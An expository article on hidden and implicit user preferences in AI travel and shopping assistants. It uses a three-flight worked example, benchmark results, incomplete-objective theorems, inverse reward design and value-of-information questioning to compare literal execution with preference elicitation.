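# Hidden user preferences in recommendation and travel-booking assistants, and why meeting the stated goal often fails to satisfy users

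## What a travel or shopping request leaves unsaid

A recommendation assistant suggests things to buy, watch or book, and a booking assistant also makes the purchase. The goal that either one is given is its *stated objective*. Often this comes in the user's own words ("cheapest flight"), but sometimes a designer picks it, as when an online shop ranks products by how many clicks it expects them to get. The stated objective seldom covers everything that makes an outcome good or bad for the user. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight, for example, usually also minds long layovers and landing at 3 a.m. A *hidden preference* (researchers also write "implicit preference") is anything missing from the stated objective that affects how good the outcome is for the user. Decision analysts were developing ways to draw out such preferences decades before language models could make bookings.

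### Three flights and three travellers

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) includes an illustration with three flights. Flight A costs $100, takes 10 hours 15 minutes and makes two stops. Flight B costs $750, takes 4 hours 24 minutes and is nonstop. Flight C costs $370, takes 7 hours 13 minutes and makes one stop. Suppose these flights go to the same place, and three people each ask an assistant for "the cheapest flight". An assistant that takes the request literally will give each of them flight A.

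Whether A suits them depends on what they would pay to avoid hours in transit and changes of plane. A simple way to count this is

*total cost = price + (value of an hour × hours) + (dislike of a stop × stops)*

with both rates in dollars. For a traveller who values an hour at $20 and would pay $20 to avoid a stop, flight A comes to 100 + 20 × 10.25 + 20 × 2, or $345. The same sum for every flight, and for two travellers with higher rates, gives these totals in dollars, with each traveller's best flight in bold:

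| Flight | Price | Time | Stops | $20 an hour, $20 a stop | $80 an hour, $50 a stop | $150 an hour, $100 a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 10h15 | 2 | **345** | 1,020 | 1,838 |
| B | $750 | 4h24 | 0 | 838 | 1,102 | **1,410** |
| C | $370 | 7h13 | 1 | 534 | **997** | 1,553 |

The three users make the same request, word for word, but the best answer is different for each. Taken literally, "cheapest flight" means the user doesn't care how long the trip takes or whether it has stops, which isn't true of any of them.

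The literal reading does not hurt the travellers equally. The one who values an hour at $20 loses nothing, because A was the right flight anyway. The $80 traveller ends up $23 worse off than with C, which is too little to justify a conversation. The $150 traveller loses $428, more than the whole fare on flight C. At $50 a stop, A and C tie when an hour is worth about $72.50, so an assistant that guessed $70 for the $80 traveller would pick the wrong flight, but the traveller would lose only that $23.

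The total-cost formula is an example of a *utility function*, a rule that scores each option for one user by weighing its attributes, though here a lower score is better. The formula is crude because it adds the same cost for a second stop as for the first, and for an hour at midnight as for an hour at noon, and it ignores bags, airlines and arrival times. Its rates are also invented, and how much real travellers differ is an empirical question. Qiu and colleagues instead describe each user by four features (departure time, duration, stops and price). For each feature, the user has a strong or weak preference for high values, a strong or weak preference for low values, or no preference. This gives 624 possible users, some of whom prefer longer flights.

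### Conditions and trade-offs

Before it searches, an assistant usually turns the request into a *specification*, a list of conditions that an option has to meet. It has to fill in some of those conditions itself or get them from the user. Andrew Jordan, chief technology officer of the travel-software company Travelport, told Mills (2026) in *Seeking Value* that a vague request for a trip to New York still has to result in a trip to the right city, on the right day, at the right time.

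*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a request into two parts. The destination, dates and group size are fixed. The rest are preferences, which people phrase as equally strict rules even though they would readily give up most of them for something they value more. Planning software tends to treat both parts alike and consider only options that satisfy every item in the request.

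A *hard condition* rules an option out whatever its other merits. A traveller without a visa for the country where flight A connects cannot take it at any price. A *trade-off* means accepting a worse value on one attribute for a better value on another, as the $150 traveller does by paying $650 more for B than for A. The cost formula contains only trade-offs, so a low enough fare can make up for any number of stops.

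People write trade-offs as hard conditions. Suppose the $150 traveller asks for "something under $400". The assistant rules out B before comparing anything, and the best it can offer is C, which is $143 worse by the traveller's reckoning. Raising the limit to $800 lets B back in, but it also lets in a $790 flight with two stops, which the traveller doesn't want. The traveller means something closer to "under $400, or up to $800 if it's non-stop", which a list of separate cutoffs cannot express. Zhang and colleagues write specifications in this form, where either the original condition holds, or a relaxed version of it holds together with a compensating condition on another attribute. Their example is a diner who asks for restaurants rated at least 3.8 but would accept a 3.3 if meals averaged under $30.

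An assistant can also be too flexible. If it learns that users will compromise on most of what they ask for, it may treat a visa restriction as negotiable too and book a flight that the traveller cannot board. The wording of a request may not show which conditions are fixed. Zhang and colleagues reproduce this problem in their test by making one of each user's stated conditions a deal-breaker without telling the assistant which one.

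### What people say and what they choose

A *stated preference* is what a person says they want, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices imply they want. The $80 traveller asks for the cheapest flight but picks C when shown all three. The request and the choice are both evidence of what the traveller wants, though they suggest different flights.

A choice is informative because the person had to give something up, but it reveals less than one might expect. Picking C over A shows that saving about three hours and one stop is worth at least $270 to this traveller. Picking C over B shows that saving a further 2.8 hours and one stop is worth no more than $380. Both facts fit a traveller who values time at $80 an hour and avoiding a stop at $50. They also fit one who values time at $100 an hour and doesn't mind stops, and one who values time at $30 an hour and avoiding a stop at $200.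 At equal fares, the second traveller would choose an 8-hour flight with one stop over a 12-hour non-stop flight, while the third would choose the non-stop. One observed choice therefore leaves an assistant with a range of possible users, which further choices can narrow.

Choices also mislead in other ways. Someone who flew B last month may have done so because an employer was paying, or because they never saw C. Statements are limited for a different reason, since people cannot report a preference they have not yet noticed.

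### Four ways for a preference to be hidden

*ACCORD*, a benchmark (a standard test for comparing AI systems) published in August 2026, sorts hidden preferences into four kinds by how they come to light. It tests assistants on shopping and travel booking with *simulated users*, each played by a language model that has a secret list of preferences and rules about when to disclose them.

- *Held but not mentioned* ("hard underspecification"). The user has the preference from the start, it can be met, and it simply isn't in the request. Someone asks for a flight to New York and forgets to give the dates. The simulated user answers if the assistant asks, and an assistant that misses the preference gets no credit for it.
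- *Flexible* ("soft underspecification"). The user would like something but can live without it, as with a traveller who will put up with a layover but won't go over budget. Missing it costs the assistant only part of the credit. The simulated user admits to being flexible only once the assistant reports trouble finding a match.
- *Impossible to meet* ("unachievable"). The traveller's budget is below every fare on offer. The assistant has to discover this, tell the traveller, and negotiate a fallback. In one of the benchmark's examples the traveller wants a business-class upgrade for under $150 and will settle for $200.
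- *Formed only when an option brings it to mind* ("triggered"). The traveller hasn't thought about luggage until the assistant mentions a fare that includes a checked bag, and then realises that they need one. General questions don't bring it out, because at that point there is nothing to report.

The benchmark's designers chose the mix of the four kinds, so their frequency in it doesn't show how common they are in real requests. The triggered kind also only partly imitates how real preferences form. The simulated user is given the preference at the start and told not to reveal it until the assistant names the right feature, whereas a real traveller might form a different preference depending on which fares came up first.

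*Beyond Itinerary Planning* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a travel benchmark built from real queries and preferences in the logs of Amap, Alibaba's mapping service. It defines implicit preferences more narrowly, as ones the user already knows about but the assistant cannot observe without eliciting them. This definition covers the forgotten dates but not the checked bag. An assistant that asks the right questions can in principle learn every preference the user already knows about, but not those the user forms only on seeing what is for sale.

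### Four measures of success

Studies of assistants use at least four different criteria to report that one system "does better" than another, and a system can do well on one and badly on another.

*Task completion* is the most lenient measure. In *ACCORD*, it means only that the assistant produced an outcome before it ran out of time, so booking flight A for the $150 traveller counts. The benchmark separately scores how many of the user's preferences the outcome meets. Most of the models it tested finished over 90% of their tasks, but none satisfied every preference in as many as 30%.

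*Correct prediction of a choice* is a stricter standard. Qiu and colleagues show an assistant three flights, have it recommend one, and count a success when the recommendation matches the simulated user's choice. This is easy to score, but it treats all misses alike. Recommending A to the $80 traveller, a $23 mistake, counts as much as recommending A to the $150 traveller, a $428 mistake.

*Acceptance* means that the user takes the option offered, or would take it. Zhang and colleagues count a plan as acceptable if it respects the user's deal-breaker and its utility is no lower, within a small tolerance, than that of the best plan the original specification allowed. This definition suits their purpose, which is to find out what an assistant gains by revising the specification, but it is an undemanding measure of how well the user has been served. If "cheapest flight" admits only A, every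 flight is compared with A. All three flights are then acceptable for the $150 traveller, including the one that wastes $428. For the $80 traveller, A and C are acceptable and B is not.

*Satisfaction* is the user's own judgement of the outcome or the interaction, and the only way to learn it is to ask the user. None of the scores described so far does this. *ACCORD* warns that gains on the benchmark "may not directly translate to real-world user satisfaction", and it doesn't measure frustration during the conversation. Cheng and colleagues have a language model, rather than the traveller, grade the quality of each conversation from 1 to 5 on criteria such as planning and the usefulness of follow-up questions. Satisfaction is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on what the user knows and when they are asked. The $150 traveller may be content with a $100 ticket when booking, having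 never seen flight B, but much less content during the second layover.

### What an assistant might act on

These distinctions matter more when software makes the purchase. In November 2026 Vayo (2026), a company owned by Booking Holdings, announced that its travel agent could book every part of a trip. But the same month United Airlines banned AI agents from making reservations for travellers, citing security risks and possible breaches of federal rules, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*.

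There are four main views of what such an assistant should base its choices on. The simplest is that it should carry out the request as given, so people who say "cheapest" get flight A, and anyone who wanted something else can say so. The second is that it should ask users what they prefer, through a quick question about layovers, a survey or a longer interview, and use the answers. Researchers call this *preference elicitation*, a term that also covers learning from test choices. The third is that what people do is a better guide than what they say, so the assistant should infer each traveller's rates from the flights they chose before. The fourth is that people don't fully know what they want until they see what is available, so the assistant should show them flights A, B and C and learn from how they react.

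## The view that the assistant should carry out the request as given

A literal assistant books flight A for all three travellers in the example. Two of them would have been better off with another flight, but defenders of this view think the user should choose the goal.

People who hold this view argue mainly that the traveller has the authority to decide what counts as a good result, because the trip and the money are the traveller's. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes a similar relationship in agency law, where one party instructs another to act on its behalf and under its control, as a client does with a lawyer. A travel agent who is asked for the cheapest ticket and buys a more expensive one has spent someone else's money on a guess. The traveller may also have reasons the agent doesn't know about, such as an employer who reimburses only the lowest fare.

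A literal assistant is also easy to check. Anyone can confirm that A is the cheapest flight by sorting the same list by price. No similar check exists for the claim that C is "best for you", because it depends on weights inside the assistant. If the assistant books C, the extra $270 might reflect the traveller's dislike of long journeys or a commission from the airline, and the traveller has no easy way to tell which. A literal assistant's mistakes are also easier to correct, because someone who dislikes the result can add "non-stop" and know what will change.

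Finally, a wrong guess may cost the user more than a literal reading would have. Suppose the user asks for the "cheapest" option, and the assistant assumes this is the $80 traveller and books C. If the user is the $20 traveller, that guess costs $189, while booking A for the $80 traveller costs only $23. If those are the only two possibilities, A is the better bet unless the assistant is more than about 89% sure that the user is the $80 traveller.

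That argument depends on which travellers ask for the cheapest flight. If half of them would pay $150 to save an hour, C beats A by about $40 on average. But people who would pay that much have little reason to ask for the cheapest flight, so the real share is probably lower.

### From request to search

In software built on this view, a language model turns the request into a specification and a search program retrieves options from a database. The system then discards any that break a condition and ranks the rest by the stated objective. For "the cheapest flight from Boston to Denver on 3 March for two", the conditions are the cities, the date and the number of seats, and the objective is the lowest fare. Flight times and stops are not in the specification, so they cannot affect the result.

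This design suits researchers because a program can grade the output without consulting a traveller. Xie and colleagues built the TravelPlanner benchmark on that basis in 2024. *TREK* (2026) describes the task as querying six travel databases and writing one plan for a trip of several days. The plan must be consistent with the databases, meet the user's explicit requirements (such as a budget), and satisfy a set of "commonsense" conditions. *LLM-based Personalized Travel Planner* (2026) reports that in one version of the test the agent receives all the information it needs at the start, and in another it has to retrieve it before planning.

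Even a benchmark about following requests includes some things that users leave unsaid, in its commonsense conditions. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (2026) explains that these conditions test whether an agent applies ordinary knowledge without explicit guidance. For example, a plan should not send the traveller to the same restaurant every night. But the conditions are the same for everyone, and the score does not account for preferences that vary from person to person, such as how much a traveller minds spending an hour in an airport.

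The test is much harder than it first appears because a plan passes only if it meets every condition. *Behavior2Trip* (2026) reports that plans by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, met 75.1% of the commonsense conditions, but only 5.7% of the plans met all of them. Some drop is expected, since a plan with eight independent conditions, each met 75% of the time, would meet all eight only 10% of the time. When the user's own requirements were also counted, GPT-4.1's final pass rate was 1.5%. The best agent in the original 2024 test, built on GPT-4-Turbo, had a final pass rate of 0.6%.

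*Behavior2Trip* also introduces an eight-billion-parameter agent, trained to infer preferences from people's behaviour, which scored 9.0%. That agent is small by current standards and GPT-4.1 is old, so neither score shows the best AI can do on TravelPlanner. Researchers still use the benchmark in late 2026, but newer ones are broader. *TravelEval* (2026) grades plans on six dimensions and found that all 12 approaches it tested, including leading models, had trouble planning a whole trip well. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated traveller to judge 18 models and found that they tended to produce feasible but exhausting itineraries.

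A low TravelPlanner score means the agent failed to carry out its specification. Better models should reduce such failures, but they don't help with preferences missing from the specification.

### When the wording settles the choice

If a request already identifies what the user wants, the assistant may have nothing left to infer. Gan, Tang and Liu (2026), in *Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences*, tested this with personal agents that choose among "skills", meaning outside tools such as a fare-search service. They used 60 skills, six in each of ten subject areas, and created 50 simulated users, each with a hidden tendency to favour some skills over others. Each agent had 500 rounds with each user, learning after every choice whether it was right, and then handled 50 new requests.

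A tenth of the requests named a skill. In the main experiment, the rest gave no clue about which skill the user preferred. "Order me a cappuccino" doesn't identify which of several coffee-ordering services the user likes. In a further experiment, the researchers replaced some of these with requests that described the right skill without naming it. One asked for a service that could search routes between cities, compare fares by date and link to booking partners, a description that fitted only one of the six travel skills. The table shows the percentage of correct choices as the share of descriptive requests rises. All the language-model agents used Qwen3-30B.

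| What the agent had to go on | No requests descriptive | One third | Two thirds | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request only, no memory | 23.7 | 48.6 | 70.4 | **93.4** |
| Request and the user's five latest successful choices | 24.7 | 50.6 | 72.2 | **93.9** |
| Request and a full record of successes | 32.6 | 47.9 | 60.4 | 74.4 |
| Request and estimated preference percentages | 25.7 | 45.0 | 60.7 | 77.0 |
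| Separate statistical program, with the model checking only for a named skill | **45.6** | **50.8** | 55.6 | 62.5 |

When every request identified the skill, the agent without memory did about as well as the best agent with memory. Giving the model preference statistics cut its accuracy to 74–77%. Gan and colleagues conclude that in this situation "plain LLM execution is the right and simplest design".

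The drop may overstate how harmful the statistics themselves are. The prompt containing the preference percentages also included an instruction to use any skill the request named, and otherwise to prefer the skill with the highest percentage. The descriptive requests never named a skill, so a model that followed this instruction would have set aside a good description in favour of the user's habit. A prompt that gave the description priority might have caused a smaller drop.

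The agent with no memory scored lowest and was close to guessing. It could follow the 10% of requests that named a skill and had a one-in-six chance on the rest, for an expected score of 25%. The best agent scored 45.6%. Even an agent with perfect knowledge of the users would have scored well below 100%, because each simulated user's choices varied randomly between requests.

The case for literal execution therefore depends on how much the request specifies. "Cheapest flight" lies somewhere between the cappuccino and the fare-search service, since it specifies only what to minimise. The study also counts only matches with a simulated user's choice, so it doesn't show whether real people would like the results.

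### What travellers want AI to do

Travellers' answers in an October 2026 survey from Mews, which sells hotels software for bookings, prices, payments and check-in, seem to support the view. According to Mews' *Travelers want AI to track room rates, not plan their itinerary* (2026), 63% of travellers would let AI watch hotel rates and 56% would let it translate for them, but only 44% would let it plan their itinerary. Euronews covered the survey in *What do travellers want from AI?* (2026).

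Cavling (2026), in *Ny undersökning*, reports that the survey covered 3,250 travellers from France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Sweden, the UK and the US, and that 57% would rather keep control of the trip than let AI make the decisions. Augustin (2026), in *Nya studier avslöjar*, reports that Mews ran the survey in the summer. Augustin also mentions a study of 12,000 people in 14 countries by SiteMinder, another hotel-technology company, in which price-watching also came top.

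Mews has a commercial interest in the answer, because its software does the kind of routine, behind-the-scenes work that it argues AI should mostly handle. The numbers also measure what people are willing to let AI do, not how satisfied they would be afterwards. The itinerary question is about handing over the planning of a trip, and a traveller could refuse that but still want an assistant to remember that they hate long layovers.

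The answers about personal data fit the authority argument better. In Cavling's account, 61% accepted AI using wishes they had supplied themselves, and 56% accepted it using their past hotel stays. Support fell to 43% for their online behaviour and 34% for information from social media. People were more comfortable with an assistant acting on what they had told it than on what it had picked up elsewhere, though a majority also accepted it learning from their past hotel stays.

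Price-watching is also an unusually safe job for an assistant that follows requests literally. Once a traveller has chosen a room, the software only has to detect when that room gets cheaper. The location, bed and street noise stay the same, so a lower price is better. Searching a city for the cheapest room is less safe because all of those can change.

Many people want to make the final decision when they are spending money. A report by Skift Research and McKinsey, described in webindia123's *More than 70% of travellers rely on AI for planning* (2026), found that 71% of travellers were comfortable with AI producing initial ideas, but 74% preferred to complete bookings themselves. It also found that 52% would trust automated booking more if they could review and change the details first. The article gives no sample size.

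### The developers' own guidance

The companies that build the leading assistants don't ask them to be strictly literal. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells it to interpret requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". In its examples, someone who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its argument changed, so changing it would be too liberal.

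The constitution also says that Claude should consider the purpose behind a request and the unstated standards a response should meet. For example, a programmer probably wants Claude to keep using the language they are already working in. But Claude should also respect the user's right to decide. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way that Claude disagrees with, Claude may raise its concerns but should then fix it the user's way. If a request is truly ambiguous, Claude should ask what the user means.

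OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, takes a similar position. The assistant should follow explicit instructions and reasonably address what they imply, without overstepping. If a request seems to conflict with the user's broader goals, the assistant should point this out and leave the decision to the user.

Under this guidance, an assistant asked for the cheapest flight could not quietly spend $750 on flight B, but it could offer A and mention that C costs $270 more and saves three hours. This keeps most of the literal view's appeal, since the traveller still decides and can check the result. Neither document gives a way to calculate when a difference is large enough to mention, and an assistant that listed every alternative would soon be as tiring to use as a search page.

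### A better search, a worse flight

The formal objection to the literal view starts from the fact that an assistant can get better at its stated objective while becoming worse for the user. Suppose the assistant in the example has so far searched only a few large airlines. An upgrade lets it combine tickets from dozens of carriers, and it finds a new cheapest flight, D, which costs $90, takes 19 hours and makes two stops. The table shows the total cost of A and D to each traveller, in dollars.

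| Flight | Price | Time | Stops | $20 an hour, $20 a stop | $80 an hour, $50 a stop | $150 an hour, $100 a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 10h15 | 2 | 345 | 1,020 | 1,838 |
| D | $90 | 19h | 2 | 510 | 1,710 | 3,140 |

Even the thriftiest traveller, for whom the literal reading had worked perfectly, is now $165 worse off. D saves $10 but takes 8 hours 45 minutes longer, so it suits only someone who values an hour at less than about $1.14. The travellers made the same request as before, and the assistant carried it out more thoroughly. If the assistant had been minimising each traveller's total cost, the wider search could not have hurt anyone, because the assistant could have kept the earlier choice.

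Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind. In their model, the state of the world has *L* attributes (for flights, these would be cheapness, speed and directness), and a person's utility rises with every one of them. Limited shared resources restrict which states are possible, so once those resources are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that covers only *J* of the attributes, where *J* is smaller than *L*. The machine then keeps raising the objective's value toward the highest possible level, or without limit if there is none.

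Their opening theorem is that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its floor. If an omitted attribute were above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a stated attribute. That would improve the objective, so the process could not have settled. Ending at the floor need not be a disaster, because the floor may be quite tolerable.

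The main theorem identifies when fully optimising an incomplete objective is certain to be disastrous. It applies to any level of utility *u*, however low, for which the possible states with utility of at least *u* form a *compact* set. Here, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and that no attribute can grow without limit while utility stays at *u* or above. If the set is compact and the floor of an omitted attribute is low enough, fully optimising the stated objective must push utility down to *u* or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the compactness condition is also necessary. If the set isn't compact for some *u*, there is an incomplete objective that the machine could fully optimise while utility kept returning to at least that level.

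The proof of the main result extends the earlier one. Compactness guarantees that, among all states with utility of at least *u*, one scores best on the stated objective. If the floor is low enough, lowering an omitted attribute of that state a little frees resources to raise a stated one. The new state then scores higher on the stated objective than any state with utility of at least *u*. A machine that maximizes this score must therefore end up with utility below *u*.

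Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total utility is the sum of these four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective because the other two are harder to measure. Suppose the two stated attributes start at 3 each and the other two at 6.4 each, for a total of 18.8. As the system shifts resources towards the stated pair, total utility rises at first, peaking at 20 when all four attributes equal 5. After that, each further gain in the stated pair is smaller than the resulting loss in the other two. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends with 7.1 on each stated attribute and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1.

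Because users' welfare rises before it falls, a designer who tested the system early would see both the objective and welfare improving. The same can happen with flights. Moving from a $400 fare to a $100 one may be a real gain for a thrifty traveller, while saving the last $10 takes up most of their day.

Flight search doesn't match the model exactly. The assistant picks from a finite list, so it can't lengthen a journey indefinitely, and the loss is limited too. But the same mechanism applies, because airlines can charge less for seats with inconvenient hours and connections, and searching by price alone will find those seats.

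### The request as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that gives weight to a stated objective without treating it as everything the person wants. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava, which her instructions don't cover. A robot that follows those instructions literally would drive into the lava.

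Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat Alice's instructions as evidence about her true goal, written with certain surroundings in mind. Instructions that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in her tests as the ones she wrote, so the robot should regard both as possible and avoid lava until it knows more. They compare this with how people understand language. A listener who hears that some of the apples are red infers that not all of them are, because the speaker would otherwise have said "all".

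Their model assumes that people choose a stated objective that works fairly well in the setting they have in mind:

*P(stated objective | true goal) ∝ exp(β × how good the result of the stated objective is by the true goal)*

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and β represents how carefully people choose. A larger β means the person is more likely to have stated the objective that serves them best. The robot then applies Bayes' rule to what Alice wrote to infer what she probably wants.

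Suppose, in the flight example, that the three travellers are equally likely to be asking and that each considers only flights A, B and C. Each can ask for either the "cheapest" flight, which leads to A, or the "fastest", which leads to B. The value of a result is the negative of its total cost, and β is 0.01 per dollar. The $20 traveller would then say "cheapest" 99% of the time, the $80 traveller 69% of the time and the $150 traveller about 1% of the time. An assistant that hears "cheapest" should therefore assign probabilities of 58%, 41% and 1% to the $20, $80 and $150 travellers.

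Weighted by those chances, the average total cost is $633 for A, $732 for C, $950 for B and $1,021 for D, so the assistant books A. With no information about who was asking, C's average total cost was $40 lower than A's, but the word "cheapest" makes it more likely that the traveller is the thrifty one, which puts A ahead. When the choice is among A, B and C, an assistant that treats the request as evidence therefore books the same flight as one that takes it literally. When D is added, the literal assistant switches to D, while the assistant that treats the request as evidence stays with A.

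Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method in a simulated grid with dirt, grass, targets and lava. Combined with a cautious planner, the method led the robot around the lava, while a robot that followed its instructions literally went through it. In a variation, the designer had no label for lava, but the robot still avoided it because the raw sensor readings were unfamiliar.

A defender of the literal view can reply that this method reintroduces guessing. Its answer depends on the assistant's assumptions about which kinds of traveller might be asking, how likely each one is, and which flights the person had in mind. A backpacker who often takes 19-hour journeys to save a few dollars may mean exactly D. But the literal reading is also a guess, since it gives no weight to the attributes the person left out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares the designers of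 AI systems with people who draft contracts. Both have to put what they intend into terms that someone can carry out, and those terms omit part of what they intended.

### Where the objection fails

The objection matters only if the attributes the request omits can get much worse. On a short route where every flight is non-stop and takes about 90 minutes, the cheapest might be ten minutes slower than the next. A traveller who values time at $150 an hour then loses time worth $25, and one who values it at $20 an hour loses about $3. In the extreme case, the software watches the price of one hotel room, and nothing else about the room changes.

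The objection also fails when the omitted attribute improves along with the stated one. A traveller who asks for the fastest flight doesn't need to mention stops, since flights with fewer stops tend to be quicker. B is the fastest of the four flights and the only non-stop. The theorem doesn't apply to such a pair of attributes, because its proof relies on the machine improving one attribute by making another worse. But asking for the fastest flight leaves out the price, and the $20 traveller would lose $493 by flying B instead of A.

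A limited search also offers some protection. When the assistant could see only A, B and C, "cheapest" was a good instruction for the thrifty traveller. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among several that discuss reducing the risk from a badly specified objective by limiting how strongly a system optimises. Searching fewer airlines would be a crude way to do that, since the assistant might also miss a flight that is both cheap and quick.

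Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell relax their own assumptions and show that a person can gain if the machine takes account of the attributes left out of the objective, or if the person can revise the objective along the way. An assistant could apply the first idea by looking for the lowest fare among journeys of ordinary length, which would exclude D even if it knew nothing about the traveller. The second only requires the assistant to pause before payment instead of buying D at once, so that a traveller who sees D can add "under 12 hours" and get A.

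Both repairs deal with flights that almost nobody wants. Neither reveals whether a particular traveller would pay $270 more for flight C.

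## The view that the assistant should ask, by question, survey or interview

The direct way to find out whether a traveller would pay $270 more for flight C is to ask. People who favour asking agree with defenders of the literal reading that the traveller has authority over the trip, and add that the traveller should supply the missing preferences so the assistant doesn't have to guess. But asking takes the traveller's time, and the answers help only if they predict what the traveller would decide.

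### What a question is worth

Suppose the three travellers in the running example are equally likely to be asking, and the assistant can book flight A, B or C. If it knows nothing else, its best choice is C, which has the lowest average total cost at $1,028, compared with $1,068 for A and $1,117 for B. If it knew which traveller was asking, it would book A for the $20 traveller, C for the $80 traveller and B for the $150 traveller, and the average would fall to (345 + 997 + 1,410) / 3, or $917. Knowing the traveller's type is therefore worth about $111, minus the value of the effort spent answering. One question that takes $5 worth of effort is worth asking, but forty questions that take $3 worth each would add up to $120, more than they could save.

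Most people would struggle to say what an hour of their time is worth, so the assistant might ask about a specific trade instead. It could ask whether the traveller would pay $270 more to save three hours and one stop (C instead of A), or $650 more to save six hours and fly non-stop (B instead of A).

| Question | If "no" | If "yes" | Average total cost | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | $1,028 (book C) | – |
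| $270 more for C? | Must be the $20 traveller: book A | Could be the $80 or $150 traveller: book B | $952 | $76 |
| $650 more for B? | Could be the $20 or $80 traveller: book A | Must be the $150 traveller: book B | $925 | $103 |

Asking only the $650 question achieves most of the possible $111 gain. It works better than asking only the $270 question because the two travellers it leaves grouped together can both take flight A, and only one of them is worse off for it, by $23.

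These values depend on what the assistant already knows. An assistant that treats the word "cheapest" as evidence, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose, has almost ruled out the $150 traveller before it asks anything. Learning the traveller's exact type would then save only about $13 on average. One quick question may still be worthwhile, but a questionnaire would not be.

Unreliable answers also reduce the value of asking. If every traveller had a one-in-five chance of answering the $650 question wrongly, the question would be worth about $36 instead of $103, again assuming that the three travellers are equally likely.

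### Deciding when to ask

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, turn this calculation into a rule that a language model can follow during a conversation. For each question it might ask, the assistant computes

*value of the question = expected result if it acts after hearing the answer − expected result if it acts now*

where the first term averages over the possible answers. The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds the cost of asking, and otherwise makes its choice.

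The language model uses the conversation so far to estimate how likely the user is to have each possible preference, such as wanting a lower price, wanting a higher one or not caring. For each multiple-choice question, it then estimates how likely each answer is and how that answer would change the first estimates. After the user replies, it repeats the procedure.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on flight choices with simulated users. Each user was a scoring rule based on eight features of a flight. The assistant saw five of the user's earlier choices, could ask questions, and then had to pick one of three new flights. Its score was how good the pick was under that user's scoring rule. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and the scores in the last column include a deduction of 0.05 per question.

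| Method | Questions asked | Score | Score after cost of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Tell the model to ask if it is unsure | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Ask until the model reports 90% confidence | 2.82 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Always ask four questions | 4 | **0.36** | 0.16 |
| Value-of-information rule, question cost set at 0.01 | 1.49 | **0.36** | **0.28** |
| Value-of-information rule, question cost set at 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

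Asking doubled the score, and an average of about one and a half well-chosen questions worked as well as four. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, always asking four was slightly worse than never asking. The confidence method did poorly for the number of questions it used. A model's confidence that it has the right flight doesn't show how serious a mistake would be or whether another answer would help.

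The rule's estimates were rough, however. When the researchers set the penalty for each question at 0.05, it stopped asking too early. A version set to 0.01 asked more questions and scored higher even when the 0.05 penalty was applied. In a guessing game with a very high penalty per question, the rule asked too many and did worse than an assistant that asked none. In a shopping test, where the researchers had deleted details such as size and colour from the requests, the rule raised the score from 0.54 to 0.63 with about three questions, but the 90% confidence method did just as well.

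No real travellers took part, and the researchers chose the penalty for asking a question. A real assistant would need to estimate how much its users mind being interrupted, which probably varies from user to user as much as their feelings about layovers.

### Questions written by a language model

The flight test used closed questions about known features, but an assistant that can hold a conversation can also ask about things its designers never listed. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) called this *generative active task elicitation*, or GATE, and tested it on 388 real people.

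The researchers gave GPT-4 a subject and the conversation so far, and told it to write a short, jargon-free question that would reveal as much new information as possible. In one version, the model asked yes-or-no questions ("Do you enjoy reading articles about health and wellness?"). In another, it asked open questions, such as what the person's hobbies were and why they liked them. In a third, it made up examples, such as an article on fusion cooking, and asked the person to judge each one.

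After five minutes of this, the participant judged a new set of cases. GPT-4 read the transcript and estimated the probability that the participant would say yes to each case. Li and colleagues scored GPT-4 on the probability it gave to the participant's actual answer, and on how quickly that probability rose during the five minutes. The topics were which online articles the participant would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like.

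For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes writing a description of their preferences. In the article test, two more groups labelled real articles by whether they would read them.

GATE did better than the written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons of final accuracy, and in 7 of 10 when speed counted too. The yes-or-no version beat the descriptions in all three subjects, although the difference for bread-stealing could have been chance, since each group had only about 20 to 30 people. For articles, GATE also beat the labelled examples, and open questions did especially well. Participants found answering questions no more mentally demanding than writing a description, and often less so.

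People also overestimated how complete their descriptions were. Those who had described their taste in articles rated how fully they had covered their preferences at an average of 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. After seeing the test articles, they lowered this to 3.9. For bread-stealing, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. These results weaken the literal view's argument that anyone who wants something else can say so, because people may not notice what they have left out until they see an example.

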